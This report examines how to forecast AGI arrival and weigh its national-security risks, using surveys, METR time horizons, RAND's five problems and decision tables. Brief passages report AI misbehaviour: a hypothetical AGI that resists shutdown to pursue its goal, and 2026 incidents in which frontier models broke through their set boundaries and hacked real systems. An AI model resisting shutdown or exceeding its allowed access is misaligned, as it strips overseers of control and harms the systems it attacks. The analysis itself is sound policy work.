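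Much of this argument concerns what scientists should try to build, and a government can prepare for AGI without wanting it, as it does for a pandemic. But the false consensus is a danger for planners too. If an admiral takes AGI to mean software that could command a fleet and a budget official takes it to mean a better chatbot, they can agree on "AGI by 2032" without agreeing on what follows from it. Several people in the IST survey rejected the term for similar reasons. One told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that AGI and superintelligence were not useful constructs for informing policy.

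Planners can instead define specific capabilities, as participants at the Capitol meeting proposed. For example, an official could ask when an AI system will be able to find and exploit a flaw in a power station's controls without human help, rather than when AGI will arrive. Experts may still disagree about the date, but they will be forecasting the same event. But a list includes only the abilities somebody thought of, and part of the worry about AGI is that one system would have abilities nobody had listed. It therefore seems sensible to keep a broad AGI forecast as a rough guide to how much could change at once, and to base specific decisions on specific capabilities.

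### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting probability judgments from people with relevant knowledge. The organisers choose a panel, define the event and ask each member for several dates, each matched to a probability. In an example from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 sees a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, a 50% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2050. The organisers check that each member's dates run in order. They usually report the median, the middle answer when all are ranked, so that a few extreme views do not distort the result.

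A good panel also explains its reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute launched such a panel in June 2025 and describes the method in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Over the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. Readers can use these explanations to see whether two experts who both answer 2040 agree or chose that year for incompatible reasons.

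The main weakness of expert forecasts is that experts in AI are not necessarily experts in prediction. Weather forecasters learn each day whether they were right, but no AI researcher has ever seen AGI arrive. Answers can also mean less than they seem to. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of its panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who answers 20% for "rapid" expects a fifth of the panel to choose that description, which is different from giving rapid progress a 20% chance. The institute revised its report after readers raised the problem in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

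### Forecasting platforms

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can register, predict when an event will happen and change the prediction as news comes in. The site combines the forecasts and scores each person after the event. Good scoring rules reward people for reporting what they believe. The Brier score, one such rule, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 by reporting 30%. Reporting 50% to seem bold would worsen their expected score to 0.25, and reporting 0% would worsen it to 0.30.

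Scoring disciplines forecasters less on AGI, because someone who predicts 2050 will wait decades for a score. A forecasting platform also needs criteria that a moderator can check, and these may not match what people care about. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes tests including a basic conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. That question has much harder tests, including assembling a model car. An AI without robot hands would fail that test even if it could run a devastating cyber campaign.

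A government might soon get similar forecasts from software. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, at a fraction of the cost of a human team. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that such systems did much worse on conditional questions, meaning questions about how one event would affect another. Planners need answers to these most, for example to learn how much sooner AGI would arrive if Congress paid for the crash programme that its China commission proposed in 2024.

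### Extending a trend

A forecaster can also measure how fast AI is improving and assume it will keep improving at that rate. Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon for this. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. They fit a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, so a model with a horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR also publishes a stricter 80% horizon.

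To turn this into a date, the forecaster picks a horizon that would amount to AGI, or to a step on the way, and counts how many times the present one must double:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, relies heavily on this trend. It predicts when there will be an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed this would require an 80% horizon of three years of human work, and that horizons doubled every 5.5 months. By April 2026 he had lowered the required horizon to one year and the doubling time to four months.

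In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a one-year horizon is 9.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling, that would take 37 months, until June 2029. Kokotajlo's older assumptions require 10.9 doublings at 5.5 months each, which would take five years, until May 2031. Changing these two uncertain numbers brings the date forward by almost two years. Kokotajlo's own median is earlier than either date, at mid-2028, because his group's model also allows progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

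The formula depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot settle. Software tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, so success at them may not carry over to diplomacy or running a hospital. The target horizon is largely a guess. Shortages of money, electricity or chips could also slow the trend.

METR can also no longer measure the newest models reliably. When a model completes most of even the longest tasks, its success rate does not fall to 50% within the range of the test, so researchers have to infer the task length at which it would. One or two lucky successes can then change the estimate by many hours. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of the early Mythos model at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. To measure a one-month horizon, METR would need a large set of month-long tasks and have to pay skilled people to spend a month on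 each. By the time it had finished, AI companies might have released several new generations of models. The latest points in the trend, which matter most to forecasters extending it, are therefore the least certain.

### The survey of national-security professionals

Most AGI surveys question AI researchers or skilled forecasters, but IST surveyed the people who would have to act on the answer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. They invited 350 people, and 111 (about 32%) completed the survey. They offered each person $150 to answer more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most people answered online, and 16 answered in an interview.

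Some 87% of respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in the intelligence agencies. They included retired generals and former under secretaries. Of all respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

Survey respondents were asked to give the calendar year in which AGI-like systems would emerge, at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. The published report describes this question but does not give its exact wording. The definition, human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, does not specify whether "human-level" means an average person or an expert, and it sets no limit on cost.

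The median best guess for AGI's arrival was 2032. Some 63% of respondents expected AGI by that year and 80% by 2035. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds that the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040. The median forecast for the move from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people thought it would never happen. Many respondents also saw a real risk of catastrophe.

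The 90% figure, 2040, is less reliable than the best guess. Seventeen people gave dates that were out of order, such as a 10% date later than their 50% date. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept these people's best guesses but discarded their other two dates, so the 90% figure is based on at most 94 people. About one in seven people made this mistake, which suggests that experienced officials are not used to expressing uncertainty as a range of dates. Agencies that want such forecasts from their staff would probably have to train them.

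A larger problem is that the survey probably attracted people who consider AI an important policy issue, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. Officials who think AGI is a distraction had less reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on it. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the work and was a partner in the wider project. IST is open about the report's methods and states that its funders do not determine its conclusions, but the partnership may have influenced who accepted the invitation. The results are good evidence of what a well-connected group of AI-minded security professionals believes, but they do not show what the whole national-security workforce believes, let alone when AGI will arrive.

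The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) notes that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. It closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If asked in August, the same people might have given earlier dates.

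### Comparing the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, while the IST survey was also open, and got a very different answer. It asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

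People often quote the 2050 figure alone, which makes AGI sound more certain than the panel thinks it is. The panel's answers imply an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.

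| Source | Who answered | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coders | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US security professionals, 2026 | AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 50% by 2032, 90% by 2040 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes hard tests, including assembling a model car | Median of October 2032 |
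| AI Impacts | AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | About 40% by 2050 |

Much of the spread in the forecasts comes from differing definitions. Automating software engineering is one step towards automating every office job, so Kokotajlo's date should come before the panel's. The panel's date also depends on when its members recognise AGI, which might be some time after it first exists. But definitions probably don't explain the whole gap between the security professionals and the panel. The median security professional is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by about 2040, while the panel's answers imply a chance of little more than 20%.

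Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, but this is true of only some forecasters. They cite the AI Futures Project and the Metaculus question on weakly general AI, which has an easier target than their own. They do not mention the panel's median of 2050, even though two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

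### How good past forecasts have been

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but predictions about the steps towards it can be checked, and many recent ones were too cautious. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long METR's best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for the early Mythos model. The median expert did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030, but a model would reach it before the end of 2026 if horizons kept doubling every four months. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

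Todd (2026) found the same pattern in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and the "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd also judged his own forecasts from March 2025 to be too slow.

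Famous predictions have a quite different record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and judged that four had failed, all because the event did not come in time. The failed forecasts were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct forecast was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five forecasts are a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

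These findings are compatible because forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's test results would improve and overestimate how quickly it would change workplaces, where customers, regulators and old computer systems slow adoption. A model may read scans as well as a radiologist years before a hospital lets it work alone. Planners may therefore need two dates, one for when a capability exists and a later one for when it changes an economy or an army. An adversary willing to skip safety checks could shorten the gap.

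Some forecasts can't be scored because they don't define AGI. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published his annual *State of AI Report* with nine predictions for the following year, the last of which was simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich gave no definition, so nobody will be able to say whether he was right. Benaich does grade his own predictions, though. Of the ten he made the year before, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

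Whom officials ask matters as much as the method. Company leaders see unreleased models, but they also have products to sell and policies to promote. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he had moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously. Officials should treat such statements partly as inside information and partly as lobbying.

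Superforecasters have less to gain, but they have also changed their minds. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a median chance of 20.5% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2050. Five AI specialists gave 46%. Answers from the superforecasters on the 2026 panel imply a chance of about 40% by 2047, roughly double the 2022 superforecasters' figure, although the definition of AGI had changed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable.

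A forecaster who expects to shorten their timeline next year already has a reason to shorten it now, so a run of earlier dates from everyone does not mean the next revision will be earlier too. In late 2026 several prominent forecasters shortened their timelines again after a new METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi thought many of them were catching up with evidence they had seen months before, while others were overreacting. He considered superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but warned against plans that would fail if it took longer.

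### What the dates mean for a five-year budget

The Pentagon plans its spending five years ahead. For a budget that runs from 2028 to 2032, the security professionals' median forecast implies a 50% chance that AGI arrives before the budget ends. The expert panel's published answers don't include a figure for 2032, but spreading its 20% chance by 2039 evenly over the 13 years from 2027 gives about 9% by the end of 2032. The panel's actual estimate may be lower, since the experts probably put more weight on the later years.

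The $2 billion programme described earlier would prevent $20 billion of damage, but only if AGI arrived by 2032. With the security professionals' estimate of 50%, its expected benefit is $10 billion, five times its cost. With the panel's estimate of 9%, the expected benefit is $1.8 billion, slightly less than the cost. An official who trusted the security professionals would fund the programme, and one who trusted the panel would reject it.

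The dates also affect when work has to begin. If the Pentagon starts building a secure computing site in 2028 and takes five years, the site will open in 2033. Under the security professionals' forecast, there is an even chance that AGI will arrive before then. Under the panel's forecast, there is about a 90% chance that the site will be ready in time, so officials could reasonably spend a year or two improving the design.

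The 2032 and 2050 forecasts concern different events, and the panel's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it would be a mistake to plan for the midpoint, 2041. A planner could learn more by asking both groups when AI will have a specific capability that matters for defence, with no limit on cost and no requirement that the system be on sale. If their answers moved closer together, that would suggest that much of the disagreement had come from the definition. If the answers stayed decades apart, that would suggest that the groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, and officials would have to choose measures that make sense on either view.

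## Estimating what AGI would do to national security

A government cannot decide how much to spend on preparing for AGI from its arrival date alone. The $2 billion programme described earlier was worth funding on some forecasts only because the example assumed that it would prevent $20 billion of damage, and nobody has measured the damage AGI would do. Analysts usually study the possible effects by assuming that some capability already exists and tracing how people and states would use it.

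In testimony to a Senate armed services subcommittee in March 2025, Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could instantly do the work of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1% of the profession. If the company lets defenders use the model first, they might repair flaws in banks and power grids before anyone exploits them. If a hostile intelligence service steals the model, it might use it to attack those systems. Estimating AGI's effects therefore requires predicting a chain of events, and the estimate is only as reliable as the least reliable of those predictions.

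### RAND's five hard problems

Mitre's testimony (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, describes five ways AGI could endanger national security but gives no probability for any of them. It draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd.

**Wonder weapons.** AGI might give the first country to get it a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a system that could find and exploit flaws in an enemy's cyber defences so well that a single attack would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in cyberspace. A country would have to get this capability well before its rivals and use it before they repaired their systems. The attack would also have to work almost perfectly the first time, and the victim might still be able to retaliate with missiles. Mitre gave a talk in June 2025 to SMA, a Pentagon research programme. SMA's summary of the talk,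 *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), notes that no such weapon existed.

**Systemic shifts.** AGI might instead change the balance of power as armed forces adopt it at scale. It could, for instance, make submarines easier to find, or favour large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. An OpenAI paper on international security makes a similar case. Its example is the marine chronometer, a clock built for merchant ships that let sailors work out their longitude. European navies could then reach countries that had been safe from them. On this view, the country with the best AGI laboratory could still lose ground to one whose army reorganised faster.

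**Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to an amateur, step by step, how to make a dangerous weapon. Mitre acknowledges that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but he thinks AI that can carry out tasks may make the practical work easier too. The size of this danger depends on what stops would-be attackers now. If most fail because they cannot do the laboratory work, better instructions will change little.

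In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security warned that AI could help attackers plan and carry out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). In the IST survey of security professionals, 70% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop biological weapons. Mauro reported that at the event where IST presented the results, Melissa Hopkins, a health-security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said she found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Their doubts deserve some weight because they know the most about the practical obstacles.

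**Artificial entities.** An AGI might act independently, in ways its makers did not intend. In Mitre's extreme case, it resists being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its goal. Part of this has already happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents from July and August 2026 in which frontier models broke through the boundaries set for them and acted against real computer systems. They conclude that AI can now carry out a hack from start to finish on its own. For Mitre's extreme case to occur, a system would also have to keep going while its operators tried to stop it.

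**Instability.** Countries racing towards AGI might stumble into war. Mitre argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology, since a government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may strike first. This could happen even if AGI never arrives, so a long timeline is less reassuring here than for the other four problems. In the IST survey, 54% of respondents thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

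### Where the problems call for opposite policies

In his June talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one of these problems may make another worse. A government that fears a rival's wonder weapon has reason to develop AGI quickly and in secret. But moving quickly leaves less time to check that the system will stay under control. Secrecy also forces the rival to guess how close the government is to AGI, which makes a pre-emptive attack more likely.

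Governments face a similar conflict over access. If wide adoption of AGI matters most, a government should give it to as many soldiers, officials and companies as possible. If the government worries more about amateurs with biological weapons, it should limit who can use the most capable models, because each new user might misuse the system or let someone steal it.

In a video published with his testimony, Mitre advised the government to look for paths to a wonder weapon and to prepare for a loss of control. An agency can do both until a promising military model fails a safety test and officials have to decide whether to delay it. The list of five problems does not rank them, so officials cannot use it to decide which of the two matters more.

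Researchers have used game theory to study this choice. A RAND model treats it as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of reaching AGI first and the perceived risks, including uncontrolled AGI and war between great powers. The model suggests that countries will still have an incentive to go faster, though RAND cautions that it leaves out much of the real race's complexity. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. The results of such models depend on how large leaders believe the dangers are, which nobody has been able to measure.

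Some analysts think governments should live with the conflict rather than try to resolve it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects constant tension between rivalry with China and the need for some coordination. It advises policymakers to manage that tension and avoid both unmanaged competition and unrealistic hopes of cooperation (CNAS, 2026). *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever path AGI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This approach is attractive when nobody knows which problem is the largest, but officials would still have to choose when preventing one disaster makes another more likely.

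### Two assessments for the US government

In 2022, Congress used the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act to require the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate a wider assessment comparing catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale, and an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction.

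RAND, which runs a research centre for the department, produced the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines AI alongside asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each hazard, it describes the causes, how the risk is likely to change over the next decade and how it might be reduced. The researchers estimated likelihood and consequences only where they thought this was feasible.

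Willis and colleagues could estimate the likelihood of some natural hazards. Geological records suggest that a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years, which implies a chance of roughly 0.2% over the 30 years Congress asked about. They gave no figure for AI. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on human decisions about safety and use, among many other things. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling, and could not say with any confidence how much the risk would change over the next decade. They wrote that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, destabilise governments and economies, or leave people without control over their own future.

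Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century were also too far apart to be usable, ranging from negligible to more than 80%. But analysts understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well, so an emergency planner can still work out what a city would need after an attack. For AI, both the likelihood and the effects are in doubt.

Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, called the assessment "well done" and an excellent starting point, though he wrote mainly about its findings on climate change. Its treatment of AI has weaknesses that matter for planners. Willis and colleagues list response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain, yet for supervolcanoes they include an untested idea to contain the ash with tents in the stratosphere. Some preparation for an AI disaster is possible despite that uncertainty, because a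 government can practise running hospitals without computers even if it doesn't know how the disaster would begin.

Willis and colleagues also recommend that governments develop plans when "adequate evidence" supports the assessment of a risk. If officials applied this rule strictly, they might put off planning for AI until a disaster supplied the evidence. Willis and colleagues partly guard against this by also recommending that governments adapt their planning to uncertainties they cannot resolve.

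The State Department commissioned an action plan from Gladstone AI, a small American company, which published it in 2024. The plan was based largely on interviews with officials, experts and people who worked at AI companies. Its proposals went further than RAND's and included legal limits on the computing power companies could use to train models. Confidential interviews can bring out worries that employees would not voice in public, but outsiders cannot check what was said, and worried people may be more willing to talk. A limit on computing power would also miss dangerous models as training became more efficient, a weakness the Future of Life Institute described in June 2024.

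### Probability times consequence

Risk analysts usually combine likelihood and damage in one formula:

expected value = the sum, over all outcomes, of probability × consequence

This works well for the car insurer described earlier, which has thousands of customers and a record of their crashes, but it works badly for AGI. Suppose two advisers are assessing a hypothetical programme to speed up American AGI development. They agree on the value of each outcome, and put the damage from a loss of control at $200 trillion, an amount that Willis and colleagues consider possible in a nuclear war. They also agree on every probability except one.

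| Outcome | Value | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States gains a strategic advantage | +$2 trillion | 30% → +$600 billion | 30% → +$600 billion |
| Criminals steal the technology | −$1 trillion | 20% → −$200 billion | 20% → −$200 billion |
| People lose control of an AGI | −$200 trillion | 0.1% → −$200 billion | 1% → −$2,000 billion |
| **Expected value** | | **+$200 billion** | **−$1,600 billion** |

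The first adviser, who puts the chance of losing control at 0.1%, would approve the programme, and the second, who puts it at 1%, would reject it. That difference changes the total by $1.8 trillion. If both became certain that the programme would bring a strategic advantage, the total would rise by only $1.4 trillion. A committee could therefore study the military benefits for months without learning anything that mattered as much as which probability was right. No existing record could settle that, and most people would call both probabilities "very unlikely".

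The total also does not show the range of possible outcomes. The first adviser's figure of +$200 billion looks like a modest gain, but the table contains no such outcome. The country might gain an advantage worth $2 trillion or suffer a disaster a hundred times as large. A senator who saw only the average would not know that either was possible, and might not think to ask for measures that reduced the danger while keeping most of the advantage.

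Putting a dollar figure on the outcomes is also difficult. Someone who counts the lives of future generations would value the loss from human extinction at far more than $200 trillion, and with a high enough figure, even a tiny probability of extinction would determine every policy decision. More research on AI will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about values.

The formula is still useful for finding the point at which a decision changes. The programme in the table breaks even when the chance of losing control is 0.2%, so the advisers only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below that level. They should also report the outcomes separately. Analysts can also compare policies without agreed probabilities, for example with regret tables, which show how much each choice would lose in each possible future.

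### What security professionals fear

Surveys provide numbers that the Homeland Security assessment did not. In the IST survey, the median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or higher. According to Mauro, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said at the survey's launch that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, but the median respondent thought it probably would not.

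The median is a poor summary because the answers clustered at both extremes, and the middle half ran from 15% to 75%. An official who planned for a one-in-three chance would be using a figure that much of the group would reject as far too high or far too low.

Losing control of an AI system need not mean catastrophe, since the system might escape its operators for an afternoon and do little damage. About one in four of the survey's respondents gave a probability of 10% or more for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, so the median was below 10%.

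The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe people would accept. Its organisers took the idea from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge the odds that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. Of the people who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above the level they considered acceptable.

"At or above" includes people whose two answers were the same, so someone who estimated the risk at 1% and was willing to accept 1% would be part of the 61%. The figure also combines people who expect a high risk with people who would tolerate hardly any. Compton's colleagues could use nuclear physics to calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AGI would behave. The 61% is good evidence that many people in this AI-minded group are uneasy about the present course,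 but it cannot show that the risk is too high.

Respondents' answers about safeguards may be more useful to a planner, because an agency can test safeguards on its own systems without agreeing on the odds of catastrophe. The survey asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene, and restore safe behaviour. About 26% thought this would be difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was set up.

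### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to its panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies an overall chance of about 31% by then.

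These figures are high partly because the threshold for harm is low. AI far less capable than AGI could make an error in train-control software that kills 50 people. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The 62% estimate is a reason to improve the safety of power grids and water systems, but it provides little information about AGI.

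The panel also considered a disaster in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which would be over 800 million deaths at the present population. The institute asked about two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the other, it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
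|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which fits the two later dates, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. Multiplying the 2030 figures by 800 million deaths gives an expected toll of 640,000 with slow progress and 8 million with rapid progress. The same experts' answers for slow and rapid progress therefore differ about as much as the two advisers' answers do.

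Slowing AI down would not necessarily remove the whole difference. A world in which AI advances quickly may also have fiercer competition between countries, and some of the added danger could come from that competition. The institute claims only that the comparison partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress.

The experts also compared risks across hazards, which Willis and colleagues avoided. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if it progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. An official could reasonably cite this as a reason to include AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in emergency planning. The forecasts would not justify dividing the budget in those proportions, because they are judgements made without the evidence that Willis and colleagues found missing, and because a dollar may reduce one risk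 much more than another.

The panel's written reasons show where better evidence could come from. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a very large one occurred. That depends partly on what governments prepare in advance, so a forecaster who learned that the United States had rules ready for a serious accident would have reason to lower the estimate.

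## Choosing policies that do not depend on one date

Officials who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on a policy if its results would be acceptable whichever of their predicted dates is right. Analysts can look for such a policy by writing down the downsides of each option for each possible arrival date.

In an invented example, a government can wait, prepare modestly, or start a crash programme. Modest preparation means training staff to test AI models and rehearsing for emergencies. The crash programme would build new laboratories and secure data centres. AGI could arrive in 2029, in 2036, or not by 2050. Losses are in billions of dollars and include both the harm AGI does and the cost of preparing for it.

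| Policy | AGI in 2029 | AGI in 2036 | No AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Modest preparation | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Crash programme | 20 | 25 | 60 |

Waiting costs nothing if AGI does not come, but it is the worst choice if AGI arrives in 2029, because nobody will be ready. The crash programme limits the harm if AGI arrives in 2029, but wastes $60 billion if AGI does not come. If AGI arrives in 2036, the crash programme does worse than modest preparation because much of its expensive equipment will be out of date.

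### Expected loss

The probability-times-consequence formula described earlier gives each policy's expected loss. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2029, a 30% chance of arriving in 2036, and a 50% chance of not arriving by 2050. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 0, or $32 billion. The same calculation gives $15.5 billion for modest preparation and $41.5 billion for the crash programme, so the government should prepare modestly.

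Because people dispute these probabilities, the analyst should also try others. If the chance of 2036 stays at 30% and the chance of 2029 is p, the chance of no AGI by 2050 is 0.7 − p. The expected losses are then:

- wait: 100p + 12
- modest preparation: 45p + 6.5
- crash programme: 49.5 − 40p

Modest preparation has the lowest expected loss until p passes about 51%, and the crash programme has the lowest above that. Waiting is not the best choice at any value of p. An adviser who puts the chance of AGI in 2029 at 5% and one who puts it at 45% would both recommend modest preparation, so the government would gain nothing from a study to find out which of them was right.

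To compare policies by expected loss, forecasters and analysts still need one definition of AGI, a probability for each date, and a loss for each policy in each future. Even when forecasters supply a probability, it may not show how little they know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with three hidden sides. Of the three visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6, if the hidden sides are all blank, or as high as 4/6, if they all have stars. Someone who had to give a single number might reasonably say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars, but that number would not show that half the die was unknown.

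Lohn calls the lower figure "belief", the strength of the evidence for something, and the higher one "plausibility", what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. He applies the two terms to the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. In a study he cites, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and a worried group put it at 25%. An expert who says 25% may have solid evidence on both sides or hardly any on either. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

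The same questions would help with arrival dates. An adviser might report that the evidence supports at least a 10% chance of AGI in 2029 and cannot rule out a chance as high as 45%. In the invented example, that is enough to choose modest preparation, because the whole range is below 51%. However, belief and plausibility are not always the limits of the probability, and they are least likely to be when experts contradict each other, as they do about AGI.

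### Minimax regret

A government can also compare policies by their regret, which requires no probabilities. A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss from the policy that would have been best in the future that occurred. If AGI arrives in 2029, the best policy is the crash programme, which loses 20. Waiting loses 100, so its regret is 80.

| Policy | Regret, AGI in 2029 | Regret, AGI in 2036 | Regret, no AGI by 2050 | Largest regret |
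|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Modest preparation | 30 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 15 | 60 | 60 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the government chooses modest preparation because it has the smallest number in the last column. This policy never leaves the government more than $30 billion worse off than it could have been. Officials who disagree completely about the date can use this rule if they agree on the list of futures and the losses.

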